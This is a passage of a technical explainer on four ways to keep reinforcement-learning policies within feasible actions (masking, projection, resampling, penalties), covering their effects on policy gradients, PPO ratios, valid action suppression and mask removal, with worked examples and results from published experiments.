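# Masking, projection, resampling and penalties as ways to impose constraints on learned policies

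## What are the four ways to constrain a learned policy?

Masking, projection, resampling and penalties are four methods for keeping a learned policy to a set of permitted actions. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability for each action in each state. An action might be a set of torques for a robot's motors, a move in a game, or the next word in a text. Many possible actions are not permitted, because motors have torque limits, network links have capacities, games have rules, and a program that reads a language model's output may accept only one format. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) cites a figure of 1,837,080 for the full list of actions in the computer game Dota 2, and an action drawn at random from a list of that kind will typically be invalid.

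The permitted actions in a state form its feasible set. Masking removes all other actions before the policy chooses. Projection moves an infeasible choice to the nearest feasible action. A related method, action replacement, swaps it for a feasible action that need not be close to it. Resampling draws again until it gets a feasible action. A penalty doesn't change the chosen action but penalizes violations during training, which steers the policy away from them. Since the policy usually learns while the constraint is in force, each method affects learning as well as behaviour.

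### Policies and how they learn

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy draws an action $a$ from its distribution $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the current state $s$, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step on, usually with each reward multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ just below one for every step of delay. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy. The advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average action in that state. If two equally likely actions lead to returns of 10 and 6, the value is 8 and the advantages are +2 and −2.

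Nobody knows these quantities beforehand. Actor-critic algorithms therefore train two things at once, the policy (the actor) and a learned estimate of future reward (the critic), as Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The critic's estimates feed the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected return $J$:

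$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\right].$$

The first factor inside the brackets is the change in parameters that makes the sampled action more probable. The advantage scales that change, and reverses it when the action was worse than average. In practice, the algorithm averages over the actions it sampled, so a mechanism that alters the sampling or the executed action also alters what the policy learns.

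According to *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the dominant policy distributions are softmax for discrete actions and Gaussian for continuous ones. In a softmax policy, the network produces a logit $l_i$ for each action, and the probability of action $i$ is $\exp(l_i)/\sum_j \exp(l_j)$. Huang and Ontañón work through a case with four actions, equal logits and a reward of 1 for every action. Each action has probability 0.25. If the policy draws the first, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which raises the logit of the drawn action and lowers the others. No action is better than another, and these updates cancel over many draws. Weighting by the advantage, which is zero for all four actions, also removes the noise from each draw. According to the survey *Reinforcement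 Learning* (2024), the high variance of such estimates is one reason for slow convergence, and a learned value function is one way to reduce that variance.

In a Gaussian policy, the network usually outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each component of the action, such as the torque of each motor. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so learning from a good action above the mean raises the mean. A Gaussian gives some probability to every interval of real numbers, however remote, so a raw Gaussian policy will sometimes sample actions outside a bounded feasible set.

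A language model fits the same scheme. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, take the state to be the prompt plus the tokens so far (tokens are the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and the action to be the next token. Each action appends its token to the state, and the reward arrives only when the model emits its end-of-sequence token. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training language models, also describes a coarser view in which the whole response is one action and the episode ends after a single step. The choice of view affects how a constraint is applied. A rule such as "the output must be valid code" directly sorts whole responses into feasible and infeasible ones, but a mask on tokens requires working out which next tokens can still lead to valid code.

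### Limits on every action and limits on expected cost

A constraint may bind every single action or only an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations, and two of them frame most of what follows. In a constrained Markov decision process, as the term is most often used, each action carries a cost $c$ beside its reward, and the expected total cost over an episode must stay within a budget $\xi$:

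$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h}\gamma_c^{\,h}\,c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \xi .$$

A limit on every action instead requires $c(s_h,a_h)\le \xi$ with probability one at each step $h$. Suppose $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the budget is 1 per episode, and there is no discounting. A policy that commits no violations in nine episodes out of ten and ten violations in the other satisfies the budget, because it averages one violation per episode. With $\xi=0$, it breaks the per-action limit at its first violation.

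A limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state falls between these, and a carefully chosen cost can enforce it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total over a run of $T+1$ steps to be at most zero. Without discounting, the total equals the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so the condition keeps their expected number at or below $\delta$. The probability of entering any unsafe state cannot exceed this expected number, so it is also at most $\delta$. The condition is stricter than the probability limit, however, and can rule out policies that meet it. For example, a policy that enters the unsafe region in one run out of a hundred, and then spends fifty steps there, meets a 1% limit on probability but averages 0.5 unsafe states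 per run, fifty times the 0.01 that the cost condition allows.

Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) point out in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* that algorithms for expected cost can keep a long-run average under a threshold but do not enforce a limit at every step of training and deployment. Masking, projection, resampling and replacement can enforce a limit at every step, but a penalty on its own, like the expected-cost methods, does not.

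Enforcing a constraint at every step requires a way to tell feasible actions from infeasible ones before they take effect. In a game, the rules determine which actions are feasible. For physical systems, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that computes an overestimate of the states the system could reach after an action, and accepts the action only if all of them are safe and leave a safe way to continue. The test may reject harmless actions, but it never accepts a dangerous one if the model behind it covers everything the real system can do. Not every constraint allows such a test. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which have a formula that a program can evaluate, from implicit ones, which a learned function must check. Enforcement of an implicit constraint is therefore only as reliable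 as the learned function is accurate.

### The mechanisms as operations on a distribution

Write $F$ for the feasible set in the current state and $Z$ for the feasible mass, the probability that the unconstrained policy puts on $F$. Masking replaces the policy by

$$\pi_F(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s)/Z & \text{if } a\in F,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Masking restricts the policy's original distribution to the feasible set and rescales it to sum to one, which gives the truncated distribution. This is easy to program when actions are discrete. Huang and Ontañón overwrite the logit of each infeasible action with a large negative number such as $-10^8$ before applying the softmax. In their four-action case, masking one action raises the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33. Masking requires knowing the whole feasible set in every state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for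 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, presents software that uses a formal model of a small grid world to compute the risk of every state-action pair and passes the learner a true-or-false mask at each training step.

When actions are continuous, the members of $F$ cannot be listed, so masking needs a mathematical description of the set and the integral that gives $Z$. That integral is generally intractable in several dimensions, as Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) point out in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues use "masking" to mean a linear map from the full range of actions to a smaller feasible box. This map also changes actions that were already feasible, and it does not in general produce the truncated distribution.

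Projection acts after the draw. It leaves a feasible action alone and sends an infeasible one to

$$a'=\arg\min_{\hat a\in F}\ \lVert \hat a-a\rVert ,$$

so all the probability outside $F$ lands on its boundary. A solver has to find the closest point at run time, which calls for a set of inequalities that it can handle. Control barrier functions, which turn a limit on states into a limit on actions, are a common source of these inequalities. Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex feasible set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), because the closest point is then unique. Projection also needs a distance between actions, and for discrete actions a sensible one may not exist: no chess move is "nearest" to an illegal one in any obvious sense.

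Resampling needs only a yes/no check of whether an action is feasible, and the feasible set may have any shape. Hung and colleagues draw actions from the unconstrained policy, test each one, and accept the first that is feasible. The accepted action again follows the truncated distribution. The chance of $k$ rejections followed by a feasible action $a$ is $(1-Z)^k\,\pi(a\mid s)$, and summing over all $k$ gives $\pi(a\mid s)/Z$, the same formula as for masking. The average number of draws is $1/Z$.

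Action replacement also starts with a yes/no check, but substitutes another action if the check fails. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) sits between the learner and the environment and replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary but fixed safe one. If the learner supplies a ranked list of actions, the shield takes the first safe entry. Other designs either draw the substitute at random from the feasible set, which requires a description of that set, or call a failsafe controller. Krasowski and colleagues consider the failsafe controller the only workable option when there is too little time to compute the feasible set.

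A penalty changes the reward from $r$ to $r-K$ whenever the policy violates the constraint, and it affects the policy's distribution only through training updates. The designer needs only a signal after each violation, not a model, inequalities or an advance check. Krasowski and colleagues therefore see high potential for such soft constraints where unsafe actions do no major damage. Designers often combine a penalty with another mechanism. Hung and colleagues, for example, penalise rejected draws so that later draws fall in the feasible set more often.

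### A standard normal policy with a narrow feasible set

Suppose the policy in some state is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the feasible set is the interval [1, 1.5]. The policy puts 84.1% of its probability below 1 and 6.7% above 1.5, which leaves a feasible mass of 9.2%, so $Z=0.092$.

Masking multiplies the density inside the interval by $1/0.092$, or about 10.9, and sets it to zero elsewhere. Relative densities inside the interval don't change, so actions near 1 remain almost twice as likely as actions near 1.5. Stolz and colleagues describe an exact way to sample from this distribution in one dimension with a single draw. The method draws a random number $y$ between 0 and 1 and returns the action below which the original normal distribution has probability $0.841+0.092\,y$. For $y=0.5$ the action is 1.21. Resampling produces the same distribution by drawing from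 the standard normal until a value falls between 1 and 1.5, which takes about 11 draws on average.

Projection moves every action below 1 to 1 and every action above 1.5 to 1.5. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, call the result a clipped distribution and contrast it with the truncated one. Clipping can turn a distribution with one peak into one with two, one at each bound, while truncation leaves a single peak. In this example, 91% of the probability is at the two bounds.

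| Mechanism | Exactly 1 | Between 1 and 1.5 | Exactly 1.5 | Infeasible | Mean action | Average draws from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.22 | 1 |
| Resampling, no limit on attempts | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.22 | 10.9 |
| Projection | 84% | 9% | 7% | 0% | 1.05 | 1 |
| Replacement by a uniform random feasible action | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.25 | 1 |
| Replacement by the fixed action 1.25 | 0% | 100%, of which 91 points at 1.25 | 0% | 0% | 1.25 | 1 |
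| Penalty, before any update | 0% | 9% | 0% | 91% | 0 | 1 |

The penalty leaves 91% of first choices infeasible, so the policy has to learn to avoid them. To do this, it must both shift its mean and reduce its standard deviation. With the mean at 1.25, the centre of the feasible interval, a policy with a standard deviation of 1 violates the constraint 80% of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 violates it about 1% of the time.

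Exact masking and unlimited resampling produce the same behaviour. Masking requires a description of the feasible set and a way to compute or sample the truncated distribution. Resampling needs only a way to check whether an action is feasible, but the expected number of draws grows without bound as the policy's probability of choosing a feasible action approaches zero. Capping the number of attempts ends the equivalence, because another rule must choose the action when every attempt fails. The equivalence also applies to a single choice from one feasible set. A language model makes many choices in a row, and masking each token does not in general give the same distribution over texts as redrawing whole responses until one is valid.

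### Four measures of comparison

Gradient signal is the information that sampled actions provide about how to change the policy. In the example, projection turns draws of −2 and 0.9 into the same executed action, 1, so both earn the same reward even though 0.9 was nearly feasible and −2 was far off. Masking avoids this problem, but only if the update uses the log-probability under the truncated distribution. Stolz and colleagues found that using the unconstrained policy's log-probability instead, which is easier to compute, severely degrades performance.

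The method also affects exploration, in which a policy tries feasible actions of uncertain merit to discover the good ones. Even if the best action in the example were 1.3, projection would place 91% of the trials at the two endpoints. Random replacement would spread those trials evenly over the interval, regardless of what the policy has learned about which part is best.

Sample efficiency describes how few interactions with the environment a learner needs before its policy is good. Resampling can be slow to run and still be sample-efficient, because a rejected draw takes computation but never reaches the environment. A learner constrained only by a penalty executes, or at least submits, its infeasible actions, and each one uses up an interaction.

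Final behaviour covers the return after training, the remaining violations, and what happens if someone removes the mechanism. A penalty works only by changing the policy itself, so the network learns whatever compliance the penalty achieves. Masking, projection, resampling or replacement can make every executed action feasible even if the network still puts most of its probability outside the feasible set.

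## What does masking invalid actions do to the gradient and to what the policy learns?

Masking changes the gradient of the policy as well as its choice of action. For a softmax policy, the change follows from the formula for the truncated distribution. When the policy draws a feasible action $a$, the log-probability of that action is

$$\log\pi_F(a\mid s)=l_a-\log\sum_{j\in F}\exp(l_j),$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

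$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_F(a\mid s)}{\partial l_i}=\begin{cases}1-\pi_F(a\mid s) & \text{if } i=a,\\ -\pi_F(i\mid s) & \text{if } i\in F \text{ and } i\neq a,\\ 0 & \text{if } i\notin F.\end{cases}$$

The logit of an infeasible action does not appear in the sum over $F$, so its derivative is zero. This state therefore provides no direct signal about the masked actions, whatever the return.

In the earlier example, four actions have equal logits, and masking the second leaves the others with probability 1/3 each. If the policy draws the first action and the return is 1, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.67, 0, −0.33, −0.33). Huang and Ontañón proved that this kind of update follows the true policy gradient of the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, as the policy gradient theorem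 requires.

### Updating without the mask

A program can also use the mask when it samples an action and leave it out of the update. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. In the example, the naive gradient is the earlier unmasked one, (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). It differs from the masked gradient by (0.08, −0.25, 0.08, 0.08), which is the gradient of $\log Z$. In general, $\pi_F=\pi/Z$ for every feasible action, so

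$$\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla\log\pi_F(a\mid s)+\nabla\log Z(s).$$

The extra term raises the total probability of the feasible set. It is the same for every feasible action in a state, and an exact advantage makes it vanish on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_F}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla\log Z(s)\big]=\nabla\log Z(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_F}[A(s,a)]=0.$$

Here $A$ must be the advantage for the masked policy, which by definition averages to zero over the feasible actions. Raw returns need not average to zero. If all three feasible actions in the example return 1, the masked updates average to zero, but the naive ones average to (0.08, −0.25, 0.08, 0.08), which lowers the infeasible action's logit. If they all return −1, the signs flip and the naive update makes that action more likely.

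Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same difference as a sum over infeasible actions. They concluded that the naive gradient is sound because it both improves the masked policy and lowers the probability of invalid actions. Their derivation only partly supports this, because the weight on lowering that probability is the estimated advantage divided by $Z$, which turns negative whenever the advantage does. A consistent decrease in the probability of invalid actions would have to come from errors in the advantage estimates or from how the training algorithm processes those estimates.

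Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, does process them in a way that matters. PPO collects a batch of actions and makes several updates from it. For each action it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the action's probability under the updated policy to its probability at the time of sampling, and it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

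where clip holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. An action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and one with a negative advantage stops once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. This keeps each round of updates small. Hou and colleagues compared three ways to form the ratio. If $\rho_F$ is the ratio computed from masked probabilities throughout, they come out as follows.

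| Version | Updated probability | Probability at sampling | Ratio | Ratio before the first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy masking | masked | masked | $\rho_F$ | 1 |
| Naive masking | unmasked | unmasked | $\rho_F\,Z_{\text{new}}/Z_{\text{old}}$ | 1 |
| Off-policy masking | unmasked | masked | $\rho_F\,Z_{\text{new}}$ | $Z_{\text{old}}$ |

Suppose an update raises $Z$ from 0.05 to 0.10 without changing the relative probabilities of the feasible actions. The agent behaves as before, but under naive masking every ratio doubles, and PPO stops learning from all the actions with positive advantages. In a related result, Huang and Ontañón measured far higher divergence between successive policies under naive masking than under any other method they tried. If the measurement uses unmasked probabilities, changes in $Z$ affect it even when behaviour stays the same.

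Off-policy masking has a stronger bias. With $Z=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the ratio starts at 0.05, far below the lower limit of 0.8. Actions with negative advantages contribute nothing to the gradient, and those with positive advantages contribute at a twentieth of the usual weight. The remaining updates all raise the unmasked probability of some feasible action, so $Z$ tends to grow. This fits Hou and colleagues' observation that the gap between the masked and unmasked policies was large at first and shrank during training.

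That growth is not guaranteed. In *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation*, Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026) trained a transformer to assign routes and frequency slots to traffic in optical networks. Under heavy load, only about 1–5% of actions were valid. With off-policy masking, $Z$ could shrink until the ratio approached zero and training became unstable. They added a loss of $-\log Z$, which directly rewards probability on valid actions, and scaled down the updates from any state where $Z$ was below 0.05. Without the scaling, performance on one of their two large networks improved at first and then collapsed.

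Doherty and colleagues' results also go against the usual advice to keep the mask in the update. When they switched to on-policy masking and changed nothing else, training failed on both networks, and the policy rejected several times as many requests as a simple rule-based method. They suggest that the transformer needs the gradients through masked actions to learn useful features. The test is limited because the other settings had been chosen for off-policy masking, and the spread they plot is across parallel simulations rather than repeated training runs. Still, a given network may not learn best from the correct gradient of the masked policy.

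Value-based methods need the mask in the learning target. Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ and moves each estimate towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum must cover only feasible actions. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the reward is 0, the two feasible actions in $s'$ have estimates of 5 and 7, and an infeasible one has an estimate of 12. The masked target is 6.3 and the unmasked one is 10.8. Since the agent never executes the infeasible action, no experience corrects the 12, and the error spreads to earlier states. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Keane, Keyser and Kedziora that masked value-based learning converges if each update brings different value estimates closer together.

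### Masking against penalties for invalid actions

Most later work on masks builds on a comparison that Huang and Ontañón published in 2020. They used μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, and gave the agent 200 steps to harvest resources and carry them to a base, scoring one point for each harvest and one for each delivery. An action has eight components, such as which unit to command, what it should do and in which direction. The agent selects a unit by choosing any square on the map, but usually only two squares hold a unit that can take orders. A random choice of square is therefore valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

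One group of agents trained with a mask, while the others received a penalty $K$ of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. All trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per setting. A return of 40 counts as solving the task.

| Map | Random unit choice valid | Return with masking | Return with the best penalty | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
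| 10×10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.35% | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of training on every map and solved the task after 9% to 18% of training. On the 10×10 map, the penalised agents took between 1.6% and 3.4% of training to find a first reward, and then hardly improved. The agents with the largest penalty did worst, with a return of zero even on the smallest map. By the end, most of the penalised agents had learned to avoid the penalty by almost never choosing an invalid unit, but had not learned to harvest.

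In principle, a large enough penalty leads to the same optimal policy as a mask. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masks for language models that play chess, notes that as the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy puts no probability on masked actions. Training may not find that policy, however. In μRTS, raising the penalty made the task harder to learn.

Longer training closed some of the gap between penalties and masking. When Hou and colleagues reran the task for a million steps, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 reached a return above 30 on the 10×10 map, where Huang and Ontañón's agents had earned almost nothing. They also beat on-policy masking on the 4×4 map, but still failed on the two maps larger than 10×10. A penalty of 0.1 led to fewer invalid actions than 0.01 but a lower return.

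Masking has a smaller advantage over penalties when there are fewer actions to choose from. Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, trained two agents to assign computing tasks from vehicles to roadside servers. The agents had the same network and settings and differed only in how they handled servers without enough capacity. The masked agent levelled off after about 500,000 steps at a reward of around 280. The penalised agent took about 900,000 steps to level off, at a reward of 240 to 250. At its worst, it chose invalid actions 65% of the time, and about 3% of its choices were still invalid at the end.

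The two agents' ranking reversed when there were more servers or vehicles than in training, as the masked agent's share of accepted tasks fell faster than the penalised agent's. Sayegh and colleagues connect this to the inputs each policy relies on. Using SHAP, a method that divides credit for a decision among its inputs, they attributed 60% of the penalised agent's decisions and 52% of the masked agent's to inputs that determine feasibility, such as free capacity. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop in performance, because the difference in attribution is modest relative to its spread across runs, and attribution scores cannot show that relying on feasibility inputs caused the better performance under stress.

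In some problems, computing the mask is the slowest step. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of designing a building, where checking whether a change breaks a rule may need a long simulation. The usual fallback is a penalty, but they object that it mixes validity, which is fixed and can be learned from one attempt, with rewards, which are noisy and need averaging. A learner that learns validity through the reward may repeat a violation many times before its estimates settle.

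Reboul and colleagues propose learning the mask separately. In their model, an action is valid if a weighted sum of $d$ known features is positive. The weights are unknown, but each attempt reveals the exact value of the sum. The learner keeps every set of weights that fits the values so far and never repeats an action it knows to be invalid. Each mistake gives a new linear equation in $d$ unknowns, so there can be at most $d$ mistakes, regardless of the number of states and actions. They also show that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The guarantee depends on observing the exact value of the sum, because learning only whether the action was valid would reveal much less per attempt.

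### Valid action suppression

Training without a mask goes badly partly because the agent wastes steps on invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues identified another cause, which they call valid action suppression. While an action is invalid in every state the agent has visited, training lowers its probability. The network uses the same parameters in all states, so the probability also falls in states the agent has not yet reached, including those where the action is valid and necessary.

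One example is a corridor that ends in a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing and "right" makes progress, so each update raises the probability of "right" and lowers that of "descend". By the time the agent reaches the staircase, the policy assigns almost no probability to "descend", the only action that would take the agent further.

The analysis assumes that the logit of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a vector of features, comparable to the last hidden layer of a network, and $w_a$ is a vector of weights for that action. With learning rate $\eta$, the expected policy gradient step changes the weights by

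$$\Delta w_a=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\phi(s)\big].$$

If $a$ has a negative advantage in every visited state, its logit in an unvisited state $s^*$ changes by

$$-\kappa=-\eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big].$$

Suppression requires two conditions. First, in every visited state, the invalid action must be worse than the best valid action by some positive margin, which makes its advantage negative. Second, $\phi(s^*)$ must have a positive inner product with the weighted average of the visited features, so that $\kappa$ is positive. The second condition holds if the network represents the staircase and the corridor in broadly similar ways.

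Let $K_T$ be the sum of $\kappa$ over $T$ updates, and let all $n$ actions start out equally likely. Then, as long as the agent has not visited $s^*$,

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

The logit of $a$ has fallen by $K_T$. The changes to all $n$ logits in a state sum to zero and the exponential function is convex, so the softmax denominator cannot fall below its starting value. With 43 actions, a total fall of 5.5 in the logit of $a$ is enough to lower its probability from 0.023 to below 0.0001.

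Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of training steps $T$, but the bound is exponential in $K_T$, which need not grow in proportion to $T$. Each $\kappa$ contains the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ in the visited states, which shrinks during training. If all states had the same features and the advantage stayed constant, $K_T$ would grow no faster than the logarithm of $T$, and the bound would fall no faster than $1/T$. A $1/T$ decline is still steep early in training, when the agent most needs to explore.

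The theorem also treats the features as fixed, although a deep network changes them as it learns, and it applies only before the first visit to $s^*$. There may also be no value gap before the agent has found any reward, because an invalid action that does nothing is no worse than a valid action that earns nothing if waiting carries no penalty.

A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its distribution spread out. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a lower bound of $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$ on the suppressed probability, where $\beta$ is the weight on the bonus and $r_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. For their largest network they used $\beta=0.002$ and $\gamma=0.999$, so even with a maximum reward of 1 the bound is $e^{-500{,}000}$, too small to offer any practical protection. A larger bonus would raise the bound but also make the policy more random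 in every state.

The main experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are usually valid. The agent can descend to the next floor only if it is standing on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. Invalid actions do nothing and carry no penalty. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 1/43 (0.023) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it was between 0.5 and 1. The masked probability is higher partly because masking divides it by $Z$, but this alone would raise 1/43 to no more than about 0.2.

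The curve covers all of training, including the period after the agent begins to reach ladders, so it shows suppression in rarely visited states as well as in the unvisited ones that the theorem covers. Suppression can end, as it did in another run that had no mask but had an extra output predicting which actions were valid. The probability of "descend" fell below 0.001 and then jumped above 0.1 between about 125 and 150 million frames. Over the same period, the correlation between the network's features in states where descending was valid and in states where it was invalid dropped from about 0.75 to 0.3. Once the features differed enough between the two kinds of state, updates in states where descending was invalid stopped suppressing it where it was valid.

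After a billion frames, masking made only a small difference to the scores. The largest network scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without. Two smaller networks scored 38.3 against 36.7, and 30.4 against 26.9. In a simpler version of the game, the largest network did slightly better without the mask, at 19.2 against 18.9. Training without a mask therefore mainly slowed learning. In Craftax, the long slump in "descend" lasted for at least a tenth of training. In a MiniHack task where the agent must open doors to cross five rooms, the same type of network needed 84% of its training frames to reach the maximum return without a mask and 63% with one. A project limited to a short training run would see a much larger difference than these final scores show.

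### Removing the mask after training

Masking never updates the logits of invalid actions directly, so it avoids suppression, but the network also doesn't learn which actions are invalid. Zabounidis and colleagues found that under masked training, the features for states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid kept a correlation of roughly 0.8 or higher. The masked agent's network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where descending was impossible. The agent had learned that descending is valuable, and shared parameters raised the action's probability even where it was invalid, which is the reverse of suppression. Only the mask kept the agent from choosing it in those states.

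After the true masks were removed, the return in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The game deducts 0.1 for each lost health point, so an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. In the MiniHack task, the return fell from 1.0 to 0.3. In 2020, Huang and Ontañón had reported a much milder effect. Their agents kept a return of 33.5 out of 40 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. Huang and Ontañón concluded that an agent trained with a mask can still behave usefully without it.

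Several differences between the experiments could account for this. Huang and Ontañón masked only two of the eight action components, the unit to command and the target of an attack. Their agents could still choose invalid values for the other six during training and had to learn to avoid them, so removing the mask made new invalid choices possible in only two components. The Craftax agents trained with a complete mask, so they had never taken an invalid action.

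The games also differ in how much a mistake harms the agent. On the 24×24 map, Huang and Ontañón's agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times per episode of at most 200 steps. Nothing on that map threatens the agent, so after an invalid action it can draw again from much the same distribution, which amounts to resampling that uses up one step per draw. In Craftax, monsters attack and hunger grows while the agent wastes its turns. Drawing again also helps only if the policy samples its actions at random. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, point out that if the environment ignores an invalid action and the policy always takes its most probable action, the state never changes and the agent repeats the same invalid action forever.

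The tests also differ. Huang and Ontañón switched the mask off, whereas the Craftax figure of −0.9 comes from a test in which a learned predictor supplies the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of such a predictor in the agent trained only with masks. If an untrained predictor was used instead, its mask may have blocked valid actions at random, which would be worse than no mask.

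These explanations are incomplete, because Hou and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment in the same game and got a different result. Their agents, trained with the same kind of on-policy masking that Huang and Ontañón used, worked slightly on the 4×4 map after the mask was removed and earned no reward on the larger maps. Hou and colleagues trained for twice as long, which gives shared parameters more time to shift the logits that the mask hides. On-policy training doesn't constrain those logits, so an agent's performance without its mask may depend on chance and training length. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained with a mask will work without one.

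How well an agent performs without the mask depends heavily on the update used in training. In the same rerun, agents trained with naive masking still had a return of about 30 when the mask was removed, and those trained with off-policy masking did better. Both methods use unmasked probabilities in the update, so the logits of invalid actions receive gradients.

Zabounidis and colleagues propose a different remedy, feasibility classification. They add a small output for each action that predicts from the shared features whether the action is valid, and train it on the true masks alongside the policy. At deployment, the program masks every action whose predicted probability of being valid is below one half. Wrongly removing an action that the policy would never choose has no effect, so they weight each action's prediction error by how much it would change the policy. With this weighting, the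 largest Craftax network scored 43.2 using predicted masks, compared with 21.2 with a standard loss that ignores the policy.

The reported 2% loss from deploying without true masks comes from comparing two agents: one trained with masks and deployed with predicted ones, which scored 43.2, and one trained with no mask, which scored 43.9. The first agent scored 48.8 with true masks, so replacing them with predictions lowered its score by about 11%. Training with masks and deploying with predicted ones therefore brought no gain in final return over never using a mask. It does offer faster early learning and a list of predicted valid actions that a person can inspect and correct. An unmasked agent with the same extra outputs also predicted validity with 99% accuracy, so the classifier did not need masked training.

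A simpler option is to add a penalty to the loss based on $1-Z$, the probability of invalid actions. Since the mask is known during training, the program can compute this probability in every state, even if the agent never tries an invalid action. Lassoued and colleagues add a loss of $\lambda(1-Z)$ to teach a factory-scheduling policy its own constraints, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Doherty and colleagues use a $-\log Z$ loss for the same purpose, but its gradient is different. The combined upward push on the feasible logits is $\lambda Z(1-Z)$ for the linear loss and $1-Z$, times its own coefficient, for the logarithmic loss. At $Z=0.01$, with both coefficients set to 1, the pushes are 0.0099 and 0.99. The linear loss's push therefore nearly vanishes when the policy is furthest from the feasible set, while the logarithmic loss's push is close to its strongest.

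## What does projecting actions onto the feasible set do to learning?

Under projection, the policy's parameters control the proposed action, while the reward depends on the feasible action executed in its place, so training has to account for the step between them. Its effect is easiest to see with a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action $u=\pi_\theta(s)$ in each state instead of a distribution. The policy gradient is then a chain rule:

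$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big].$$

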